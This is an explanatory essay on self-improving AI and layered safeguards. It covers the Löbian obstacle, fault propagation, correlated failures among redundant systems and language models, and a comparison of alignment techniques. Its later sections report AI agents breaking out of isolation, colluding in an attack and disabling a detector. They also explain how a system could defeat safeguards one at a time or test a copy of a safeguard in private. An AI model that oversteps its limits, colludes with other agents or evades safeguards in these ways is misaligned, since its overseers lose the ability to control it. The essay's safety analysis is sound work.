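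Suppose a machine is deciding whether to switch on a successor that reasons within the same formal system and acts only when it has proved an action safe. The machine cannot check the successor's proofs one by one beforehand, because it is building a cleverer successor to find proofs it has not found itself. It needs a general proof that any action the successor proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof within the system they share. The machine could approve a successor that reasons within a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

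LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. ("Tiling" refers to an agent whose design repeats from one version to the next, like tiles across a floor.) The obstacle applies to changes that affect how a machine reasons, and recursive self-improvement depends on such changes. The machine can still adopt a change whose effects it can work out in full, such as a faster way of sorting a list.

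Logicians have proposed several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a scheme in which the successor reasons but does not act. The original agent makes the final decision and needs to assess only particular conclusions. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. Yudkowsky and the logician Marcello Herreshoff instead found endless sequences of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power.

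Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself. It offers two new logics that avoid this problem.

Another approach is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that, under certain conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They want these proofs to cover more capable successors, whose particular decisions nobody could predict.

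Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are severe. In their most developed theorem, each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not lead to further self-modifications, which excludes the recursive case. The agent must also know how good its best action will be before it knows which action that is. And an agent could never fully learn from experience whether a permanent change was wise, because the consequences go on for ever.

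An informal follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the requirement that an agent know the value of its best action. It finds that errors in the agent's estimate of this value add to the other errors in the argument instead of multiplying them, and that on average they fade as the agent learns. This is encouraging, but the finding that errors add applies to a single decision about whether to modify, and doesn't show how errors build up over many generations.

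None of this work shows that errors must grow. Because of Löb's theorem, a machine that required proof before each change would rarely change how it reasons, but this would not make it dangerous. The risk is that its makers would see less cautious systems improve faster and accept tests in place of proofs. Tests would miss some faults, and the outcome would depend on how many.

### A simple model of inherited faults

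A little arithmetic shows what that outcome depends on. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let x(n) be the number of faults in generation n. When the system builds the next generation, each existing fault leads to m faults in the new version, and the work introduces b new ones. Checks then find and remove a share c of the total, which is the correction rate. So

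x(n+1) = (1−c)(m·x(n) + b)

Let m be the average number of faults that each existing fault leaves in the system's next version. If m is 1, the system copies its faults, and on average their number stays the same. If m is below 1, rewriting removes some of them by chance, as when a programmer deletes an old routine that happened to contain a bug. If m is above 1, the number of faults grows. For example, a fault in a code-writing tool could cause several faults in the code that the tool writes.

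The number of faults stays bounded only if m(1−c) is less than 1. It then settles at

(1−c)b / (1 − m(1−c))

With m = 1.2, the correction rate has to exceed one sixth, or about 17%. This is what happens with 10 new faults per generation:

| Correction rate | m(1−c) | Faults in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | grow by about 8% a generation, without limit |
| 20% | 0.96 | settle at 200 |
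| 30% | 0.84 | settle at about 44 |
| 50% | 0.60 | settle at 12.5 |

Checks can miss most faults and still keep the total from growing without limit. Anthropic estimated that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind certain past incidents. In this model, that catch rate would be enough for any m below 1.5, although the figure came from ordinary software and doesn't measure how faults pass between generations of an AI model. When the catch rate is just above the threshold, the number of faults still settles at a very high level, so a small improvement in checking makes a large difference. Raising the catch rate from 20% to 30% cuts that level by more than three quarters.

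The model is too optimistic because it applies the same correction rate to every fault, when some are easy to find and others almost impossible. For example, a system might begin with 90 obvious faults, of which checks catch 50% in each generation, and 10 hidden ones, of which they catch 5%. If we leave out new faults and keep m at 1.2, the checks catch about 45% of all faults in the first round, far above the 17% needed to stop the total from growing. The total falls from 100 to about 26 over six generations, and anyone watching it would conclude that the process was working. But the hidden faults grow by 14% a generation, and by the sixth they make up most of the total. The total then starts to rise, and by generation 18 it has passed 100 again, with nearly all the faults hidden.

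A good average correction rate is therefore weak evidence of safety. It matters more whether m(1−c) is above 1 for any single type of fault. If people had checked only by reading the source code, the flaw that Ken Thompson hid in his compiler would have persisted without multiplying. Each version passed on one copy, so m was 1, and readers could not have found it, so c was 0 and m(1−c) was exactly 1.

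The correction rate c can also change over time. If the system helps to write its own tests, a fault in the tests lowers c for everything they cover. The rate may also fall if new generations arrive faster than people can examine them. A system could therefore stay on the safe side of the threshold for a long time, then cross it without any single change looking alarming.

### Bursting in adaptive controllers

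Engineers have seen something similar in much simpler machines. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, but an adaptive controller contains a model of the equipment it controls and keeps adjusting the numbers in that model as it works. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how, in the 1970s and 1980s, such controllers would run smoothly for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle down again, a pattern engineers called bursting.

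The controllers became unstable because they had kept the system so steady. The incoming signal hardly varied, so it carried too little information to estimate the model's parameters accurately. A driver who keeps to one speed on a flat road similarly learns little about how her car handles a hill. The parameters drifted with no visible effect until they were wrong enough to make the controller unstable. The resulting oscillation made the signal vary enough for the controller to estimate the parameters correctly, and the system became steady again.

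In the fault model's terms, the correction rate was close to zero during the quiet periods and high during the bursts. The errors did not grow forever, but only a malfunction reduced them. Designers could not foresee the problem by studying the controller alone, because it appeared only when the controller was running real equipment. Williams and Yampolskiy add that specially designed safety measures or more complex controllers could reduce bursting, but that the more complex controllers brought confusing problems of their own.

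An adaptive controller adjusts a few numbers and does not redesign itself, so the parallel is limited, but it is a documented case of a self-adjusting system in which good performance hid drift and helped cause it. Whether a self-improving AI could recover in the same way would depend on what its first burst did. A few minutes of oscillation in a factory may spoil a batch of product, whereas an AGI might do something irreversible or fail without producing useful feedback.

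### Models trained on their own output

Language models offer a more direct example, since one generation can supply the training data for the next. According to the survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, they now routinely train on data they generated. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that quality declines over the generations if each one learns mainly from the output of the one before. Rare material disappears first, and the output ends up narrow and distorted. They called this model collapse.

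As a toy example, suppose a model only has to learn the average height of a population. The first generation learns from measurements of 100 real people, so its average will be slightly off. It then invents 100 heights scattered around that average, and the second generation learns only from those. Each generation adds its own small error to the one it inherited, with no real data to correct it. The errors are random and partly cancel, but after 100 generations the typical error is still ten times as large as it was at the start. Very tall and very short people also tend to drop out of the data by chance, and later generations then have no way to learn that they exist.

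Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that this assumes people throw the old data away. Suppose instead that each generation learns from all the heights so far, with the 100 real ones still among them. The second batch is then half of the pool, the third batch a third, and the hundredth only a hundredth, so each new batch moves the average less than the last. The squared error can never exceed the first generation's by more than a factor of

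1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

which means that the typical error never grows by more than about 28%, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form for a simple statistical model. In experiments with text, images and molecules, they also found that accumulating data prevented collapse.

A self-training loop does not have to decay. With the same sampling errors, it can drift away from where it began or stay close, depending on whether somebody keeps the original data and continues to use it. However, keeping the original data does not correct the mistakes in it. Those carry over to every generation, just as copies of a tape measure that is two centimetres short will also be two centimetres short.

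It is also harder to apply to behaviour than to heights or text, because what people write is not a record of how they want a machine to act. The nearest equivalent would be a set of tests that people write at the outset and no later generation of the system may alter. These tests could hold the system to its starting standard only on what they cover, so it could still drift on anything their writers did not think to include.

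## When do several safeguards protect better than one?

A second safeguard might catch some of what a fixed set of tests misses. How much it adds depends on whether it fails in the same circumstances as the tests. A handful of mediocre safeguards can be extremely reliable together if they fail independently, but ten that share the same weaknesses may be hardly better than one.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

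John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures 1952, published 1956) showed how to build a dependable machine from parts that each sometimes fail. It remains the best argument for redundancy because it proves that extra parts can keep errors low throughout a long calculation.

His simplest method is to run three copies of a machine on the same yes-or-no question and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies err independently, the majority is wrong with probability

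3η² − 2η³

If three copies each make errors independently 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, less than a thirtieth as often as a single copy. But if each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

The device that counts the votes can fail as well. If it reports the wrong result with probability ε, the total error becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

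With ε = 0.001, the three copies are wrong about 0.13% of the time, and most of that comes from the vote counter.

Because errors can enter at every step of a calculation, von Neumann had the machine take majority votes throughout. He proved that this keeps the error bounded if each part fails less than 0.73% of the time. The method was impractical, because each further step roughly tripled the number of parts. By his estimate, a calculation 160 steps long would have needed more parts than there are electrons in the universe.

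He then found a method that needs fewer parts, which sends each signal along a bundle of wires instead of a single one. The signal counts as "yes" if at least 93% of the wires are on and as "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra parts switch stray wires to match the rest. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3% of the time. With 10,000 wires, it malfunctions less than once in a billion operations.

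Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need to carry each signal on a bundle of 14,000 wires to run eight hours between errors. That was impractical in 1952, but 25% more wires would have made the machine 1,600 times more reliable. But if the parts fail more than about 1.1% of the time, the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed level no matter how many wires the designer adds.

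All of this assumes that errors fall on the wires at random. Wires that split from the same source are always right or wrong together, so von Neumann separated them by scrambling each bundle before the next vote. Without scrambling, he warned, errors may be "amplified instead of canceled out", because a circuit that feeds its output back into itself can store a mistake and keep repeating it. He also admitted that it was unrealistic to give every part a constant chance of failure, whatever its history or surroundings.

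Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, with harm following only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, this happens one time in ten, so the other nine safeguards add no protection. A single safeguard that failed one time in a hundred would then protect better than all ten.

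### Failures with a shared cause

Real safeguards fall between those extremes. To estimate where, engineers can use the beta-factor model, which a risk handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets out. Let Q be the probability that a component fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting every component in the group. Each component then fails on its own with probability (1 − β)Q, and all of them fail together with probability βQ. The probability that two components both fail is approximately

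((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

Suppose that Q is 0.01 and that a tenth of failures are shared.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

The second safeguard cuts the risk about ninefold instead of a hundredfold, and the third and fourth reduce it very little. More copies cannot bring the risk below 0.001, the chance of the shared cause. Halving the share of common failures would halve that minimum.

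A less reliable safeguard can therefore be the better choice if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a company already has a safeguard that fails 1% of the time. If it adds another that also fails 1% of the time and shares half of the first one's failures, both will fail together about 0.5% of the time. If it instead adds a crude one that fails 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will fail together only 0.1% of the time. Dung and Mai similarly think research funding should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that resemble existing techniques.

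The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component. In its own models, the NRC uses records of failures at nuclear plants to estimate separately how often exactly two components fail together, how often exactly three do, and so on. Nobody has comparable records for safeguards on advanced AI, so the 10% in the table is only an illustration.

Components can fail together because they share a design, manufacturer, operating conditions, surroundings or maintenance. Varying one of these leaves the other links in place. The NRC usually groups emergency diesel generators from different manufacturers together, partly because the same people may maintain them in the same building. It also warns that different manufacturers may use the same design. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing (the seal around a pump's shaft) failed in two kinds of backup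 water pump, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a turbine. The plant's designers had varied the power source, but both kinds of pump needed packing.

### Why a copied program has the same faults

Two identical pumps rarely wear out in the same hour, so a second pump of the same design is a useful spare. Software doesn't wear out, but if a program contains a mistake, every copy contains it, and copies that receive the same input normally go wrong in the same way. In the beta-factor model, where β is the fraction of failures that affect all copies at once, β for such a fault is 1.

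A copy of a program on a second computer still protects against the first one breaking down. A firm that runs its payroll on two machines can pay its staff when one loses power. But if the program miscalculates the tax of anyone with two jobs, both machines will make the same error, and the accountant may believe the figure because the machines agree.

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. Asking several times and taking a majority vote removes occasional mistakes. If the model makes the same mistake most of the time, voting does not remove it and can make the wrong answer more likely, as with von Neumann's copies that are wrong 60% of the time.

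Engineers tried to avoid the problem by having separate teams write separate programs for the same job, a method called N-version programming. By the mid-1980s, it was in use where lives were at stake. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling the movable surfaces on its wings that help it fly slowly. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely without it. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs gave different results.

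Some advocates went much further, arguing that the individual versions could be less reliable, since voting would make up the difference, and that expensive testing would become less necessary. One suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. All this depended on people who worked separately making different mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large test of that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, check it against 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with one another.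 Each program had to pass 200 tests before it joined the experiment. Each faced a different set of tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

This produced 27 programs. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases.

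Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. In two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so sharing a classroom did not explain the joint failures.

The causes were ordinary gaps in understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in pure mathematics but sometimes give different answers on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The group's most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other people's programs.

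About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson offered two explanations, and both could be true. Some parts of a problem may be so difficult that many people get them wrong. Testing may also be better at removing unusual mistakes than widely shared ones, because the people who write the tests have the same misconceptions as the people who write the programs. If so, more testing could leave fewer faults but raise the proportion that are shared.

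Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. A NASA-led group had also tested 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and found that their failures were not independent either. The objection about size is harder to dismiss because none of the programs in the original experiment had much more than 1,000 lines, though the critics' own programs were not much bigger.

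Diversity also helped a good deal in the same data. A single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while three programs voting together failed in 0.004%, about 17 times less often. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, the gain would have been more than 600 times if the failures had been independent. In the NASA group's experiment, voting reduced the failure rate thirtyfold, from 0.6% to 0.02%. An engineer could reasonably use three versions based on these results, as long as her safety calculation didn't assume the 600-fold gain.

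Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, reanalysed the 1986 data and concluded that several average versions might well be better than one good one. He also expected their advantage to grow as the individual versions improved. This second claim is less secure, because the advantage could shrink if better testing mostly leaves shared faults behind. Knight and Leveson themselves said that N-version programming would not be their first choice, partly because hardly anyone had checked whether the same money would be better spent on testing.

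When the required reliability is very high, nobody can establish by measurement whether safeguards fail independently. US aviation rules allow critical systems in airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at this level and that informal arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. The same difficulty applies to safeguards against an AI catastrophe, and a self-improving system would also change while people collected the data.

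### How often different AI models make the same mistake

Cost was the main practical obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post, notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people are experimenting with many versions again. Having a second model check the first one's work is also cheap. Whether using several models provides the diversity that engineers used to get from separate teams depends on how different the models are.

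*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The models agree more often if they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. More accurate models also agree more often, even across developers. This could be the effect that Knight and Leveson suspected. Once a model answers the easy questions correctly, its remaining mistakes are mostly on questions with a plausible wrong answer that other accurate models also tend to choose.

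If this continues, a second model could become less useful as models improve. In an invented example, two models are each wrong 10% of the time and share 30% of their errors. By the beta-factor formula, both are wrong at once about 3.5% of the time. Their makers then halve each model's error rate to 5%, but the shared portion rises to 60%. Both are now wrong at once about 3% of the time, only slightly less than before, even though each model is wrong half as often.

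Models can share a very large portion of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference, because weaker models may also have outvoted better ones. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 people guessing at random on questions with four options would do as well.

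Three AI models from different companies made similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But this affects people too, so it is unlikely to explain such a large difference unless the models' questions were much less predictable than the people's.

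*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found lower figures for everyday calculations. Across 500 problems, the correlation between the results of any two of the five models ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. A high correlation means two models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, whether or not their wrong answers match. The highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from different companies in different countries.

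If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.38, both are wrong about 4.4% of the time, and with 0.65, about 6.9%. At the upper end of this range, the second model would still be right on about three in ten of the questions the first gets wrong. Disagreement between the models can alert a person to check, even when both are wrong, but there is no such warning when they choose the same wrong answer.

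An engineer could not put any of these figures straight into a safety calculation as β. They come from exams, forecasts and arithmetic problems, and two models might share more or fewer blind spots when looking for sabotage in a codebase. Researchers are also still working out how to separate similarity between models from the difficulty of the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and counts how often a pair gives the same wrong answer. It then compares this with how often the wrong answers of all the other models coincide on that question, so a pair stands out only if it agrees more often than the others do.

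The likely checkers for a self-improving system are its earlier versions or other models from the same company, as with Anthropic's automated reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that these pairings will share the most mistakes. A model from another company would probably be a better checker, but the pairing of Claude and DeepSeek is a reason to measure this rather than assume it.

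### Comparing seven alignment techniques

The same question applies to alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave well. Dung and Mai examined seven of them and asked which conditions could make each fail.

Three of the techniques train a model on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the judgements. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model makes them, following written rules. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will learn what the supervisor meant and not copy the supervisor's mistakes.

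The other four work differently. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a difficult task into pieces that weaker AIs can do, trains a new AI to do the whole task, and repeats the process. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains the world and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

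The table gives Dung and Mai's judgements. "Yes" means the condition could make the technique fail. "Unclear" means that they were undecided or that their summary differs from their detailed discussion.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
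| Ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | unclear |
| AIs collude with one another | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | unclear |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
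| Good behaviour in training does not carry over | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical columns, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. These three methods are also the cheapest to add to companies' existing training. Almost any condition that defeated one could defeat the other two, so a company that used all three could have less protection than three layers would suggest.

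Recursive self-improvement could cause a sudden jump in ability. Such a jump would threaten all three feedback methods, as well as debate, because each relies on a judge or supervisor who can follow what the more capable system is doing. Even with slower progress, a human judge could eventually fall behind.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the least in common with the feedback methods. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to build a Scientist AI, since it would probably be much less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future. They suggest that public institutions might fund it.

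Among the affordable options, debate and representation engineering complement each other best. A model that fakes good behaviour could fool representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Representation engineering might still work under four conditions that could defeat debate, such as collusion between the debaters. The only condition that threatens both is good behaviour failing to carry over from training. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though as far as they know nobody has yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model.

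Even this combination is less redundant than it appears. In each of the other five technical conditions in the table, except the one they share, exactly one of the two techniques still works. The pair therefore covers more conditions than either technique alone, but the working technique has no backup. Defence in depth would need a third technique that still works in the conditions where one of the two has failed.

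The table is a set of reasoned opinions, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. A "yes" means only that there is a non-negligible chance of failure. Two techniques could both be weak against deception but be fooled by different deceptive models. Some of the "no" entries are generous. Representation engineering gets a "no" for extreme ability on the assumption that people will be able to find the relevant patterns in a system far more capable than any that exists. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety evaluations and government controls. These might fail for quite different reasons and so be more useful as extra layers.

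They add that a safeguard can be useful without running all the time. If AI systems began to resist being switched off, for example, developers would benefit from having another training method ready to make resistance less likely. A method held in reserve doesn't protect against a sudden failure, but it lets people replace a safeguard that has stopped working.

### When the system looks for gaps

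The calculations so far treat failures as accidents. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents had exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that more than half had joined the attack.

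The agents were similar enough to go wrong together, though not so similar that all of them did. Their communication matters just as much as their similarity. Unlike von Neumann's wires or a set of pumps, agents that communicate can tell one another about weak points and influence what the others do, so one agent's discovery can make the whole group fail. Anyone who had studied a single agent and multiplied the probabilities would have missed this.

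A failure rate measured on random cases is also a poor guide to how often safeguards will fail against a system that searches for weaknesses. In the 1986 experiment, three programs voting together failed in 0.004% of cases, or one in 25,000. But someone who wanted the vote to fail could try 100,000 random cases on a computer and would find about four that made it fail. If he then used one of those every time, the vote would fail every time. He could find them sooner by starting with awkward cases, such as three points in a line, because programmers often get those wrong.

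A self-improving system can get harmful changes past a check without trying to, which may be how the Darwin Gödel Machine came to disable its detector. Suppose a check catches 99% of harmful changes, and the system happens to produce 1,000 of them over many generations. About ten will get through, and running the same check again won't catch them. A second check helps only if it can detect what the first one missed.

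Independent safeguards protect far less well if a system can defeat them one at a time. In Dung and Mai's example, ten independent safeguards each stop 90% of attempts. A system that has to get past all ten at once, and learns nothing from its failures, needs about ten billion attempts on average. If it can tell which safeguard stopped it, and can keep the part of its method that beat the earlier ones, it needs only about ten attempts for each, or 100 altogether. A thief can open a combination lock the same way if each wheel clicks at the right number.

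Layered safeguards regain much of their value if a failed attempt can lead to shutdown. If each blocked attempt had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the system down, the system would get past all ten safeguards only about 2% of the time. It also helps if a blocked system cannot learn which safeguard stopped it. Both remedies require people to treat a blocked attempt as a warning, and they could easily take it as proof that the safeguards are working instead.

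They also require the system to make its attempts where people can see them. A system that had a copy of a safeguard could search it for weaknesses in private and then use only a method it knew would work. If the safeguard is another model from the same family, the system may not need to steal a copy, because it can test its ideas on itself. Secrecy has some value, as it did for the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector, but secrets are harder to keep from a system that helps write its own safeguards.

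## How can an added safeguard create new ways to fail?

Some safeguards have caused accidents, a possibility that most of the calculations above leave out. In 1966, part of an emergency safety device broke off inside the Fermi nuclear reactor, near Detroit, and blocked a pipe that carried coolant to the core. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy* uses the case to show how safety equipment can make a system less safe. Anyone adding a safeguard therefore has to ask whether it will prevent more harm than it causes.

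### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he sorts systems by their coupling and by their interactive complexity, which is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways the designers did not plan. An assembly line has little interactive complexity because a fault in the middle is unlikely to combine with one at the end. A chemical plant has more because it may use waste heat from one process to warm another.

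A system with only one of these properties is easier to manage. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When part of it fails, nobody can contain the damage, but the cause is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher is absent, somebody can usually find a substitute. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so two small faults can combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before the operators work out what is happening. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. By "normal" he means that it follows from the design, not that it happens often. Accidents in which a part simply fails are far more common, and people can prevent them.

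Four things failed at once at Three Mile Island. Three of these failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of them separately. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by cutting back the flow of emergency water, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted if someone who arrived two hours in had not seen what was wrong.

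Two of the plant's pressure gauges added to the confusion by giving conflicting information, according to Williams and Yampolskiy. A second gauge is useful if the first stops working, but if they disagree, the operators know only that at least one is wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy conclude that an AI system that reports only that it has malfunctioned can be easier to repair than one that gives a wrong explanation. They still favour adding explanations if the errors are rare and limited, or if the operator knows when to doubt the explanations.

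Safety devices can increase both of Perrow's properties. Each alarm or backup valve is another part that can interact with the rest. A device that acts automatically can also shut down a pump because of one false reading before anyone has checked the reading. Perrow concludes that people should abandon, shrink or redesign some systems that could cause a catastrophe, because trying harder to run them safely will not be enough. But he does not count the Chernobyl explosion or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents, and attributes both to large, avoidable mistakes.

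### Three ways that redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the danger through common-mode error, social shirking or overcompensation.

Sagan uses "common-mode error" to mean a fault that causes all the components to fail, and an added component can introduce one. His simplest example is a jet engine. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy them. For illustration, he assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. Suppose that each engine has a 1% chance of failing during a flight, which is far too high for a real one, and that the plane can fly on any engine that still works. With one engine, the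 plane crashes 1% of the time. With two, it crashes about 0.8% of the time, and with three about 1.2%, so three engines are more dangerous than one. Extra copies stop helping when safeguards merely share a cause of failure, but here they do harm because each copy adds its own chance of destroying the rest. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to give its 777 two engines instead of three or more.

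A safeguard can be connected to what it protects in ways that are hard to foresee. During the Cold War, the US kept a B-52 bomber flying over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar stopped reporting, headquarters could ask the crew whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or communications had broken down. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and its backup at once, as it might in a real attack. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), a blog post that takes the case from an earlier book by Sagan, points out that the US might then have responded to an attack that had not happened.

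Adding guards can be dangerous because any of them might be working for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. But a larger force can also protect better against traitors. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, argues that with more guards, a site can require two people to be present wherever one person alone could cause a catastrophe. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers would be a serious problem, but one among twenty would probably make little difference.

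Social shirking happens when people do less because they expect others to act. It can affect guards, who know they have backup, but not pumps. Sagan illustrated this with witnesses to a crime, who are less likely to call the police when others are watching. In his example, a lone witness calls 75% of the time, and each extra witness makes every individual 15% less likely to call. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* presents these numbers as research findings. Bunn treats them as assumptions when Sagan applies them to guards, and shows how much depends on them.

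The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming one is enough. In Sagan's version, each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In Bunn's two alternatives, each extra guard lowers it by 15% or 5% of its current value.

| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15% each | Minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
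| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds Sagan's version less plausible because many facilities around the world employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently do not expect a sixth guard to make everyone stop working. He accepts that shirking happens but says nobody has published data on how strong the effect is. He also notes that adding guards might make existing ones more likely to stay during an attack, since guards at some US plants said they would probably run because they were hopelessly outgunned.

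Automated code review could cause shirking too. Suppose a company's engineers catch 80% of faulty changes, and an automated reviewer catches a third of those they miss, as in Anthropic's estimate. About 13% of the faulty changes then get through, down from 20%. If the engineers relax and catch only 70%, the figure goes back to 20%, so the company is no better protected than before and has also taken on the reviewer's own risks.

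Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a backup exists. Sagan applies the idea to the loss of Challenger in 1986. The joint that failed in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that one would hold if hot gas got past the other. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster, warned that cold weather might affect the seals. Four senior managers at first supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had made both rings less flexible, and both failed.

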